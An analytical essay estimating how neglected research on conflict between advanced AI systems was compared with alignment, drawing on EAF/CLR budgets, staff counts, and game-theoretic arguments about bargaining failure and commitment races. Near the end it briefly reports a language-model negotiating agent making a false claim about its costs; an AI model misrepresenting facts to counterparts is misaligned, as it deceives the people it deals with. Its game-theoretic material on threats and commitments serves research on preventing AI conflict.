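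To argue that conflict is important, the preface notes that strategic threats have endangered civilisation before, as in the Cold War. It gives no comparable support for the claim that conflict is neglected. The closest it comes is a remark that the agenda would explain several "novel or little-discussed considerations", such as surrogate goals.

Clifton's agenda gives some reasons for caution about the claim that conflict was neglected. He acknowledged that economists, political theorists, game theorists and biologists had long studied cooperation, that research on AI systems with several agents was not new, and that machine-learning researchers were becoming more interested in cooperation. He argued that advanced AI would raise problems that called for new theory. For example, AI systems might be able to inspect one another's inner workings, which would change what they could credibly promise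 or threaten. It is quite believable that few people in 2019 were studying catastrophic conflict between very powerful AI systems, but the claim is plainly false if it covers conflict and cooperation between agents of any kind.

The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, covered the agenda, and its summary and reviews appear among the comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk preface. One outside reviewer wrote that the agenda focused on neglected problems and that conflict and threats were the most plausible routes to an s-risk. This is better evidence than most of what the organisations themselves offered, because the reviewer followed alignment research closely and was not trying to promote the agenda, but it is still only an opinion given in passing.

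The same reviewer thought the agenda made sense for people who considered s-risks far more important than extinction, but did not think most people should work on conflict. The reviewer expected others to do more good through different safety research, because an AI that didn't care about humans seemed a more likely danger and easier to address with technical work. In terms of the three-factor framework, the reviewer accepted the claim about neglectedness but disagreed about scale and tractability.

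Another commenter pointed out an overlap with mainstream safety research. Many proposals for safe AI involve a human supervisor, and researchers working on them may also need to know when people find an AI's commitments credible, which was one of the agenda's questions. The reviewer accepted the connection but still would not have recommended working on those parts of the agenda. The overlap makes it harder to count the researchers in each field, because some who work on human supervision could belong to both.

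### How the object and the comparison changed

| Text | What it calls neglected | Compared with | Evidence for neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloor, June 2016 | Suffering-focused AI safety, especially fail-safe measures | AI safety that aims for the best outcome | A remark that others aim for the best outcome |
| Althaus and Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, September 2016, later edited | Reducing s-risks in general | All effort to shape the long-term future | Psychological biases; no other organisation with this main focus |
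| Daniel, 2017 | S-risks, especially work aimed only at them | Extinction risk | Use of the term "existential risk"; no other such organisation known to him |
| Baumann, *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, 2018 | Technical worst-case AI safety | Alignment | A statement that most people in AI safety work on alignment |
| Gloor's comment and essay, 2018 | Neither argues from neglectedness | – | – |
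| Effective Altruism Foundation, plans for 2019 | S-risks in general | Other causes in effective altruism | None |
| Preface to Clifton's agenda, Center on Long-Term Risk, December 2019 | S-risks from conflict | Other s-risks, and other technical ways to reduce them | None |

The organisations' focus broadly shifted from s-risks in general to worst-case AI safety and then to conflict, with two exceptions. Gloor's report of June 2016 was already about a kind of AI safety, before the September article widened the subject, and EAF returned to s-risks in general when it addressed donors in 2018.

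Narrowing the subject from s-risks to s-risks from conflict makes it look more neglected without any new evidence, because everyone who works on the narrower subject also works on the broader one. The estimate of importance has to shrink too. However, the preface suggests that threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. If that is right, the narrower subject keeps most of the importance.

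Another difficulty with the December 2019 claim is that the main organisation working on s-risks had by then made conflict its focus. Conflict was therefore probably getting more attention than accidents or malevolence among people working specifically on s-risks. The preface can still be right if one also counts people who reduce s-risks without meaning to. Alignment researchers may prevent many accidental s-risks through their ordinary work, and perhaps nobody was doing the same for conflict. But that count would also have to include game theorists and multi-agent AI researchers. The preface doesn't specify which people are included.

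At most, the group held that alignment had more people than the alternatives, and none of these texts calls it crowded. Baumann came closest when he wrote that AI safety had focused "almost exclusively" on alignment, but in the same post he described the whole field as small and the two kinds of work as complementary. Daniel said some existing AI safety work helped reduce s-risks, and EAF planned to study approaches to alignment itself.

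The organisations did not publish a direct comparison of how many people worked on alignment and how many worked on conflict, but readers can infer one from two texts. Baumann said that far fewer people worked on worst-case safety than on alignment, and his definition of worst-case safety included preventing conflicts between AI systems from escalating. If he was right, even fewer people worked on conflict. This inference holds only for researchers who aimed to prevent the worst outcomes, because Baumann's claim did not include people who studied bargaining or multi-agent AI for other reasons.

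## How many people and how much money

The plans, annual reviews and grant pages that EAF and CLR published for these years don't say how many people worked on conflict between AI systems, but they do list budgets, total staff, grants and publications. Other writers estimated the size of AI safety as a whole. These sources can be combined to estimate the ratio of alignment work to conflict work, though some of the inputs are guesses. The estimates range from 3 to 55 alignment researchers for every conflict researcher, and the range for money is even wider.

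### People working on conflict

The closest thing to a published count covers only one subtopic, acausal interactions between AI systems, in which each system adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the others will do, although none of them can affect the others. In November 2018 EAF's new grant fund paid $27,450 to free Daniel Kokotajlo, a PhD student in philosophy, from teaching for a year so that he could study these interactions. The fund managers write on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page that they considered the area neglected because "only a handful of people" had done scholarly work on it.

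The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) expected to employ 12 full-time equivalents (FTE) in 2019, on a budget of $925,000. Two half-time employees count as one FTE. The 12 covered all of EAF's work, not only its work on conflict in general, and so included its fundraising for other charities and the Zurich ballot initiative.

The totals for the next two years show that total staff is a poor measure of conflict research. In *Our plans for 2020* (2019), the Center on Long-Term Risk expected only 7.4 FTE in 2020, on a slightly larger budget of $994,000. Its staff was shrinking as it concentrated on conflict, presumably because it was giving up other activities. In *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, it then budgeted $1.83 million for 13.7 FTE.

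If FRI still received a third of the money in 2019, as EAF had planned for 2018, and staff were divided in the same way as money, about four of the 12 staff worked on research, but both assumptions are guesses. It is safer to assume that most of this research was about conflict, since the Center on Long-Term Risk described its work in 2019 as mainly on s-risks from conflicts involving advanced AI.

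Another way to estimate staffing is to look at who published. The same review lists two texts on s-risks from conflict for 2019: Jesse Clifton's research agenda and a post by Kokotajlo on "commitment races", in which agents hurry to bind themselves before their rivals do. Clifton worked for the organisation part-time while finishing a PhD in statistics, and Kokotajlo was a grantee, so together they may have amounted to less than two FTE. But the organisation also circulated nine internal articles and working papers at its workshops, so the published list understates what its staff were doing.

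The 2020 list is longer. Five of its entries deal with bargaining, commitment or cooperation between AI systems or learning agents, and six people wrote them. Clifton, Maxime Riché and Anni Leskelä were at CLR, Adrian Hutter worked at Google in Zurich, and Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer were at Duke University.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also hired six people for its research team in 2020, one of them part-time, and had about ten full-time-equivalent staff in all by the end of the year. Not all six were conflict researchers. CLR had by then taken up malevolence as a second focus, and Kokotajlo, one of the six, spent much of the year writing about AI takeover and forecasting. CLR hoped eventually to have a research lead and at least two full-time researchers for each priority area, and gave technical aspects of bargaining, malevolence, acausal trade and AI governance as examples.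 Those four areas would have needed at least 12 people, more than its entire staff.

A larger group took some interest in the subject. In 2019 the organisation sent its first research newsletter to about 70 researchers, and 21 people from leading AI safety and strategy groups, including DeepMind and OpenAI, attended its workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area. Nearly all of them must have had other jobs, and those who received the newsletter weren't necessarily working on the problem.

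For 2019, a narrow estimate is two people, counting only those who wrote the published work. A middle estimate is four, based on FRI's assumed share of the staff. A broad estimate is 12, which is certainly too high for EAF itself but allows for people elsewhere, such as the decision theorists at MIRI whose work Gloor thought relevant.

### Money for conflict research

EAF's fund made six grants in 2019, worth $221,306 in total. Very little of this went to research on conflict.

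| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Arif Ahmed, University of Cambridge | A year without teaching, to research decision theory | $81,503 |
| Tobias Pulver | A master's degree, for a move into AI governance | $63,456 |
| Wild Animal Initiative | A long-term approach to wild-animal welfare | $39,200 |
| Miles Tidmarsh and three others | Modelling cooperation in technology races | $20,000 |
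| Jaime Sevilla | A model of when actions are time-sensitive | $12,147 |
| Riley Harris | Summer schools and conferences, before a possible economics PhD | $5,000 |

(Pulver's grant leaves out a supplement of $1,941 that the fund paid in 2021.)

Only the modelling project directly addressed avoiding a harmful contest, and it dealt with races between developers rather than conflict between AI systems. The team asked for $75,000. One adviser who looked at the project closely was tentatively negative about it, and another doubted that people could yet learn much about AI races from models of this type. The fund managers gave $20,000, mainly as an investment in the team's careers.

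Ahmed's grant is less directly related to conflict between AI systems. He works on evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, even if it doesn't cause that outcome. The managers hoped that understanding this reasoning better might one day help competing AI systems cooperate, but they were unsure whether the work would ever apply to AI safety. Counted in full, the two grants total $101,503, or 46 per cent of the round.

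The fund had a broader remit from the start. *Launching the EAF Fund*, published by the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) in November 2018, lists the theory and history of conflict as only a second-tier priority, with "some chance" of grants. But it puts decision theory in the first tier, on the grounds that conflicts could create large amounts of disvalue. EAF expected to allocate between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the fund's first year. The 2019 round came to a little over $200,000, and the fund still held about $600,000 that December.

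Conflict got a larger share in 2020. The fund made about $282,000 in new grants that year, and about $156,000 of it paid for two students, Johannes Treutlein and Anthony DiGiovanni, to pursue degrees with a focus on multi-agent reinforcement learning. (In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. In the multi-agent kind, several systems learn while interacting with one another.)

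These figures give three estimates of spending on conflict in 2019, to go with the three estimates of people:

- Broad: EAF's whole budget plus all six grants, $925,000 + $221,306 = $1,146,306. This assumes that the grants came on top of the budget, which is likely because EAF reported the fund's balance separately from its own reserves.
- Middle: a third of the budget plus the two grants nearest to conflict, $308,333 + $101,503 = $409,836.
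- Narrow: two researchers at EAF's average cost per employee, 2 × $77,083 = $154,166.

### Alignment in the same years

The alignment field was also tiny when the period began. Shortly before then, Open Philanthropy estimated the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, and it knew of only a few other organisations in the area. The largest sum it listed was Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, which was to distribute the money to researchers.

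Seb Farquhar compiled the best figures for the next few years in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the share from its projects. Spending came to $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. The industry figures are the weakest because companies published no safety budgets. He estimated how much time individual researchers spent on safety from conversations with some of them, and assumed that each researcher cost $300,000 a year.

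The same review includes headcounts for the end of 2016. MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind came next with three or four FTE, most of whom had just arrived. Farquhar thought that OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5 FTE, but it isn't clear whether he meant each company or both together. Either way, the four organisations had between 10 and 14 technical safety researchers, not counting academics with grants from the Future of Life Institute. Gloor called suffering-focused AI safety neglected in the same year.

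The 2020 essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* collects estimates for later years. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe, and in 2019 that spending on AI safety was less than $50 million a year. The essay also quotes Farquhar's total of $9.09 million, which it dates to 2018.

The essay also gives several headcounts. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and the essay's author knew of 37 who worked on alignment full-time. Larks, an EA Forum author who compared the output of AI safety organisations with their budgets every year, covered about 110 researchers who published in 2019. An online discussion group with 400 members and a database of 778 names are much less useful, because nearly all the group's members were junior and the database included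 inactive people and people who worked on other existential risks.

These figures cover AI safety as its own community understood it, so they include some strategy work and perhaps a few of EAF's researchers as well as alignment researchers. Anyone counted on both sides should be subtracted from the alignment figure, but subtracting four people from 110 barely changes it.

### The ratios

The table divides low and high figures for alignment by each of the three estimates for conflict. The alignment figures are published, though some are rough and the $50 million is only an upper limit. For conflict, EAF's budget, staff and grants are published, but the middle and narrow estimates are reconstructions.

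| Estimate for conflict, 2019 | People, if alignment had 37 | People, if alignment had 110 | Money, if alignment had $9.09 million | Money, if alignment had $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: 12 people, $1.15 million | 3 | 9 | 8 | 44 |
| Middle: 4 people, $410,000 | 9 | 28 | 22 | 122 |
| Narrow: 2 people, $154,000 | 19 | 55 | 59 | 324 |

The extreme ratios deserve little weight because each depends on making every doubtful choice in the same direction. A ratio of 3 requires counting EAF's fundraisers as conflict researchers and leaving out most of the people in Larks's review. A ratio of 324 requires comparing the most that the entire AI safety field might have spent with two modest salaries.

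Going by the middle row, which is more believable, alignment had roughly ten to thirty times as many people working on it as conflict between AI systems. A ratio of 28 comes to only 2.9 points on 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, which narrowly counts as a close call.

Spending figures exaggerate the difference in effort. EAF spent about $77,000 per employee in 2019, partly because it had free office space in Berlin, while Farquhar assumed $300,000 for a researcher at a company. If every researcher did equally useful work, this gap in cost per person alone would make alignment's lead look up to four times larger in money than in people. Farquhar himself warned that a researcher who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his figures, regardless of any change in the quality of the research.

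The $9.09 million also predates the spending on conflict, and spending on alignment was growing fast. The two can be compared within a single year only for 2015, just before the period. FRI's 6.5 per cent of the spending that year came to some 72,000 francs. A franc was worth about a dollar, so the $3.28 million in Farquhar's review was about 46 times as much. FRI had not yet specialised in conflict, so the ratio for conflict alone would have been higher.

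### Which academics count

The figures so far leave out people who studied conflict for other reasons. Clifton's agenda draws on game theory, international relations, behavioural economics and multi-agent machine learning, which each had many researchers in 2019. Including them would change the count more than any of the uncertainties about EAF's staff.

The 2020 essay on academic research raised the same issue for alignment. It estimates that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI and then asks what share of their research helps to control very advanced systems. Its formula is:

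relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the part of that work that overlaps with short-term safety. S is the share that is already short-term safety research, and SL is the part of that research that also helps with long-term safety. Robustness is an example of the overlap, because a system that breaks down when its inputs are noisy is both less useful and less safe. Someone who fixes it for commercial reasons may therefore help alignment too.

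To illustrate the formula with invented shares, suppose that 95 per cent of AI research is about capabilities and 5 per cent about short-term safety, that a tenth of the capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety, and that a twentieth of short-term safety work helps in the long term. The relevant share is then (0.95 × 0.1 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.05), or 0.725 per cent, which is 609 of 84,000 academics. The essay assumes that a unit of this work is 80 per cent less effective than a unit of work aimed at the problem, so the 609 count as about 122 dedicated researchers, slightly more than the 110 in Larks's review. This fits the essay's conclusion that academics contribute at least on the same order as the dedicated field, though the essay includes a warning not to trust its exact outputs.

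Several readers thought the discount should be steeper. One argued that alignment probably requires focused attention, so people working on something else will rarely help with its core problems. This reader guessed that the dedicated groups did about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. Another pointed out that nearly every cause is related to a large academic field. Many academics study animals, for example, but nobody concludes from this that animal welfare gets plenty of attention.

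Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for conflict. If the reader's 70 per cent applies to both fields, alignment's 110 researchers represent a total effort equal to 157 researchers (110 ÷ 0.7), and conflict's four represent 5.7 (4 ÷ 0.7). The ratio is still 28. Counting outsiders changes it only if they do a larger share of the work in one field than in the other.

Outside academics probably did contribute more to work on conflict than to work on alignment. Economists and political scientists had spent decades studying why bargaining fails and wars begin, whereas few academics had a professional reason to study how to control a system smarter than they were. If dedicated researchers did only 20 per cent of the valuable work on conflict, which is purely a guess, the total effort on conflict is 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20, and the ratio falls from 28 to 8.

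Conflict would need the equivalent of another 106 dedicated researchers to match alignment's 110. If each outsider counts as a fifth of a dedicated researcher, that is 530 outsiders. Adding the 122 equivalents from the example above to alignment's total would raise the number to 1,140. Game theory, international relations, behavioural economics and multi-agent machine learning surely had more than 1,140 researchers between them. So whether the gap closes depends on how many of them were doing work that applies to advanced AI systems, and on whether a fifth is the right weight.

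CLR had some reason to think that a fifth was too high. It was building its own software environments for experiments with learning agents because it thought existing ones poorly captured the cooperation problems it cared about. A paper on how several AI systems learn to cooperate can still be of little use for understanding threats between very powerful ones. EAF had also found in 2018 that no senior academics could judge a proposal by its expected effect on s-risks, although it could consult experts on particular subjects.

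The work of 2020 suggests the opposite. Two of the five publications on conflict listed for that year came from people outside CLR. Hutter's paper grew out of conversations at one of the 2019 workshops, and Conitzer already led a research group at Duke. Oesterheld, Conitzer's co-author, had developed some of the ideas at FRI. Evidently some researchers in neighbouring fields could contribute soon after somebody drew their attention to the problem, but it doesn't follow that many were already working on it.

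There is some independent support for the view that risks of this kind received little attention. Before 2016, Open Philanthropy noted that nuclear deterrence could be upset if one country expected another to gain a large military advantage from AI. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that this might be among the most understudied serious risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy added that such scenarios had not been a major focus for MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. These are risks of war between states that use AI, which overlap only partly with multi-agent conflict.

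Conflict between advanced AI systems had almost no dedicated researchers in 2019, whether the number was two or 12. This doesn't mean that hardly anybody was producing research useful to the subject, because many economists, political scientists and computer scientists were doing work whose relevance nobody had measured.

### Critch's ratings

Critch (2020), who was outside the s-risk groups, tried to compare the research areas themselves. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scores ten areas for neglect in 2015 and 2020 and forecasts a score for 2030, with 10 meaning most neglected. Critch was concerned with human extinction and outcomes of similar moral weight, not suffering in particular. But about half his reason for writing was a worry that alignment research, with its usual picture of one human and one AI system, would not be enough to keep humanity safe,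 so he might be expected to find multi-agent work neglected.

| Research area | Simplest setting it applies to | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Several AIs | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | One AI | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | Many humans, one AI | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | One human, one AI | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | One human, one AI | 6 | 5 | 4 |
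| Human-robot interaction | One human, one AI | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning | One human, one AI | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The scores only partly support the s-risk groups' view. Multi-agent reinforcement learning gets a 4 for 2020, equal to the average of the four areas with one human and one AI. It looks less neglected than interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their decisions, but more neglected than preference learning, in which researchers try to work out what people want in a form that an AI can act on. Critch gave preference learning a 1 because the advertising industry had always needed it.

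Agent foundations has the highest neglect score of the ten areas. It includes decision theory, game theory and the study of agents with limited reasoning power, all of which matter to Clifton's agenda. Critch estimated that around half the area's progress worldwide took place at MIRI, an alignment organisation with only a small staff working on it. Agent foundations therefore belonged to both of the fields that the s-risk groups were comparing. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of computational social choice, which Critch took to include mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested parties behave well.

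These numbers are openly subjective judgements of whether an area had made adequate technical progress, not counts of the people working in it. An area with many researchers could still score highly if they had made no progress. The scores are therefore closer to the broader sense of neglect that Owen Cotton-Barratt wanted to distinguish from crowdedness.

A topic can also be more neglected than the score for its whole area suggests. Critch thought that most multi-agent reinforcement learning research did little for existential safety, because companies would mainly use it to run fleets of fast-interacting machines. He made a partial exception for research on getting separately trained agents to cooperate when their tasks conflict, which might prevent destructive conflicts. This is very close to what CLR wanted to fund, but he didn't score it separately. He did make such a distinction within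 research on fairness in machine learning, an area he considered popular by 2020, though he thought that work on fairness for the sake of society-wide safety was still quite neglected. Research on preventing conflict could easily have been neglected in the same way within multi-agent reinforcement learning.

### Two later figures

In 2022, 80,000 Hours thought that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on reducing s-risks. That estimate covers all s-risks, including those from malevolent rulers and from wild-animal suffering on other planets, so the number working on conflict between AI systems must have been smaller.

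For the same year, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had about 400 FTE, 300 of them in technical research. The total is at least eight times the number of people working on s-risks. If half of the s-risk researchers worked on conflict, which is again a guess, AI safety was at least 16 times as large as conflict research. These figures are quite uncertain. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of about 300 people working on existential risk from AI, with a range from 100 to 1,500.

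The other number comes from a LessWrong author, who guessed after the release of GPT-4 that perhaps a tenth as many people worked on s-risks from AI as on alignment. The author named CLR as the main group, with the Center for Reducing Suffering contributing to some extent and others perhaps incidentally. A tenth fits the figures for 2022 well enough. However, the ratio covers s-risks from AI in general, and both numbers date from after CLR enlarged its research team, so neither can replace the missing count from 2019.

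## Whether aligning each AI system would leave conflict between them unsolved

The estimate of 28 alignment researchers for every conflict researcher assumes that the two groups do separate work. If a well-aligned AI system would also avoid ruinous fights with other systems, everyone working on alignment was also working on conflict, and conflict was not neglected. If even a tenth of the work of the 110 alignment researchers also prevented conflict, the ratio would fall from 28 to about 7.

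CLR's researchers argued that aligning each AI system would not be enough to prevent conflict between them. Torges (2021) made this argument most directly in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, and much of the game theory came from Clifton's agenda.

### Why loyal systems might still fight

The argument assumes that several powerful AI systems will exist at the same time. They could be independent agents, but Clifton's agenda also covers groups of humans who rely on narrow but powerful AI tools.

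Torges argues that even if AI systems built by different developers are aligned, they can still end up in a war that both developers would hate. He thinks this is true whether alignment means that a system tries to do what its developers want or that it actually does what they want. He compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the American and Soviet governments came close to total nuclear war, although both shared enough ordinary human values to regard it as a moral catastrophe and would probably have preferred complete surrender.

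Under the second meaning, one can again object to the river example that a system doing what its government really wanted would have avoided the war. But developers want good terms as well as peace. A system that accepted every offer would never have to fight, but Torges expects developers to reject such a design because anybody could exploit it. A system that refuses some offers risks war, and a developer may knowingly accept that risk.

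Torges allows that alignment would be enough in one case, where the systems had identical goals and this was common knowledge between them. He thinks this unlikely when several developers are involved, though it might be more likely if each system were aligned with society as a whole and not just with its developer. Alignment research with that broader aim could reasonably be counted as work on both alignment and conflict between AI systems.

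*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also states that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. The report has more than 40 authors, from AI companies and universities as well as CLR. It isn't fully independent support, since Clifton helped to organise it, and its authors did not have to endorse every claim in it.

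### A prize worth 100

An invented example shows how bargaining between rational parties can fail. Two aligned systems dispute a prize worth 100 to each of their principals. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, but each side loses 20 from fighting.

Suppose both put their chance of winning at 50 per cent. Each expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from a fight, so both would do better with any split that gives each side between 30 and 70. Bargaining researchers call such a range a zone of possible agreement. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the zone in a sale as the range from the lowest price the seller would accept to the highest the buyer would pay. Each party knows only its own limit, so neither knows at the outset whether a zone exists.

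Now suppose that each system believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Each expects 0.75 × 100 − 20 = 55 from a fight and will not settle for less. The two demands add up to 110, so no split of the 100 satisfies both. The systems fight, although fighting leaves them only 60 in total. Neither system is misaligned, since each does what it believes is best for its principal.

More generally, if the systems put their own chances at p and q, a peaceful split exists only when

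(100p − 20) + (100q − 20) ≤ 100, or p + q ≤ 1.4.

Two systems that each estimate a 70 per cent chance of winning can still agree on an even split. When fighting would do more damage, they can agree despite larger errors in their estimates. If it did 30 worth of damage to each side, two systems that each estimated a 75 per cent chance would expect 45 from fighting and could agree on any split that gave each of them between 45 and 55. More destructive weapons therefore make this kind of war less likely, but more harmful if it happens.

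At least one of the 75 per cent estimates must be wrong, but it is difficult for the systems to correct the error by sharing information, because each gains by exaggerating its chance of winning. If the first system convinces the second that it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, the second expects 5 from a fight and will accept a settlement of as little as 5. The second system knows this, so it has reason to disbelieve even an honest claim.

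War is possible even when neither side has made a mistake. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes a country that attacks because its opponent will probably give up easily, and ends up in a real war when the opponent doesn't. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) The first system in the example can face the same gamble. Suppose the second system is either strong, with a 75 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 25 per cent chance. The second system knows which it is, but the first considers both equally likely and can make only one final offer.

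- An offer of 55 satisfies even a strong opponent, and the first system keeps 45.
- An offer of 5 satisfies only a weak opponent. The first system keeps 95 if the opponent is weak. If it is strong, they fight, and the first system gets 25 − 20 = 5 on average. The low offer is therefore worth (95 + 5) ÷ 2 = 50.

A system that maximises its principal's expected gain makes the low offer and accepts a 50 per cent risk of war. A principal who would have preferred the certain 45 needed a more cautious system, and giving an AI its principal's attitude to risk is arguably alignment work. But if the principal was happy with the gamble, the system did what they wanted.

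A second cause of war is that the parties cannot bind themselves to a deal. Suppose the systems are evenly matched today, but by next year, when the prize yields its value, the second will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. By then the first system would lose 10 on average by fighting, so it would have to accept any offer. The second system would promise it 40 to avoid a war now, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. The first system therefore does better by attacking today, which is worth 30 on average.

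Clifton names miscoordination as the third cause, with incompatible commitments as the main example. His list builds on the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of war between states. He believes it covers every way rational agents could end up in a conflict where all of them lose something, apart from a few implausible cases. It leaves out agents that don't regard conflict as a loss, for example because they are spiteful. Clifton thinks extreme spite is unlikely, but even mild spite would narrow the range of deals an agent prefers to fighting.

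### Commitment races

Commitments cause trouble because agents often benefit from making them first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats whenever they expect others to give in. An agent that binds itself early can therefore control what the others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

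The contest over the prize of 100 becomes a game of Chicken if each system can irrevocably demand 60 before it knows what the other has done. The systems are again evenly matched. If only one makes the demand, the other accepts 40, because it expects only 30 from a fight. If neither does, they split the prize evenly. The table shows a system's expected payoffs.

| | Other system stays flexible | Other system demands 60 |
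|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50 | 40 |
| Demand 60 | 60 | 30 |

If a system thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to demand 60, its better choice is to demand 60 itself. If each system puts that likelihood at 40 per cent, both demand 60 and they fight.

An agent could try to avoid this by first learning more about the other side. But as Kokotajlo points out, an agent of this kind will adapt to any commitment it learns about, so waiting puts it at a disadvantage. The agents would all be better off if they all thought longer before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

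Kokotajlo's main example involves two AGIs that don't want to bully anyone. Each commits to punishing bullies severely, but they disagree about which demands are fair. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

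The two standards can give very different results. Suppose the systems are dividing 100 units of water, and the first can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first system 33 and the second 67, so that each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If the first system follows Nash and the second follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, their claims add up to 117 units, even though each claim is based on a respectable theory of fairness.

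One objection is that an intelligent system would foresee the disaster. Kokotajlo replies that pressure to commit early might make it decide before it was wise enough to do so. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among humans. He replies that an AI could bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code, and that some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against.

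He described his claims as weakly held and was not certain that the problem was a big one, but wrote that he would not be surprised if solving bargaining was even more important than aligning an AI's values. In September 2020 he added that he considered commitment races one of the most important things to think about.

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that a system could resist the pressure of a commitment race by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks the proposed solution might work in a more limited way, by keeping a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

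### Would more capable systems bargain better?

Even if aligned systems could fall into these traps, they might be much better than humans at getting out of them. Clifton suggests that each system could make a copy of itself and let the other side inspect it. In the example with the single offer, a strong opponent could then prove its strength and receive 55 without a fight. If a full inspection would expose a weakness, the copies could inspect each other and report only what the two sides needed to reach a deal. To make a treaty binding, the systems could jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry it out.

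Clifton gives three reasons why this might not happen. A system might fall behind its rivals if it took time to become transparent. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect one another or design successors. Even very advanced systems might be unable to prove how willing they are to fight, if the only way to find out is to run resource-intensive simulations of their behaviour. The first two reasons apply mainly to the early years of advanced AI.

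None of these tools fully solves the problem of incompatible commitments, because agents must sometimes commit before they know what others have committed to. Systems could agree on a fallback for that case, such as splitting the prize evenly whenever both demand 60, so that each gets 50 instead of going to war. But a system that would get 55 under another rule has a reason to hold out for it. The two would then have to bargain over the rule and could make incompatible commitments about that too, which Torges describes as "incompatibility problems all the way down".

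Torges illustrates the difficulty with a couple who want to go to a concert together, although one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. They cannot settle which concert to choose just by being clever. He adds that two systems may start with different assumptions about how others behave, so that one considers its threat credible and the other takes it for a bluff. Training might not correct this, since a system learns to deal with the counterparts it meets in training and may later face a system from another developer.

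Torges finds a parallel in experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Average offers from students at Western universities usually fell between 42 and 48 per cent of the sum, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. People from different cultures also cooperate less well with each other, but he considers this only weak evidence because distrust of strangers could explain it too.

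This is why Torges would rather have the developers agree on a bargaining rule in advance. They don't yet know which rule would favour them, so they have less to argue about than their AI systems will. He concedes that sufficiently reasonable systems might agree on principles through discussion, and claims only that training isn't guaranteed to produce them. His argument shows that aligned and capable systems could fail to avoid war, but not that they probably would. The value of conflict research depends heavily on how likely that failure is.

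A related objection is that conflict research can wait until aligned AI assistants are able to do it. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) largely accepts this for questions that can be put off. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni recommend working now on problems that would arise too early for the assistants to help, such as an AI locking in a bad commitment or developing a preference for conflict during training. If they are right, much of Clifton's agenda could wait, and fewer people are needed now than its length suggests.

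### How current AI agents bargain and escalate

Experiments with language models give the objection some support. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI agents bargained over supply contracts while holding private information. More capable models captured more of the available gains and more reliably avoided contracts that would have left them worse off.

Some of the remaining failures also look like simple incompetence. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, tried 13 times to accept deals that would have lost them money, although they had information about their own values and costs. Safeguards blocked every attempt. One agent tried to accept a price of $55 for something worth $41.40 to it, even though it wrote in its explanation that the result was negative. Eight of the attempts came when the agents had the least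 information about each other, five when they had coarse information, and none when they had full information. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, and the theory of rational conflict isn't needed to explain them.

Another failure in the same experiments fits the theory better. When Claude Sonnet 5 negotiated with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one side made a false claim about its costs and the two did not reach a deal, which is a very small example of the incentive to misrepresent private information.

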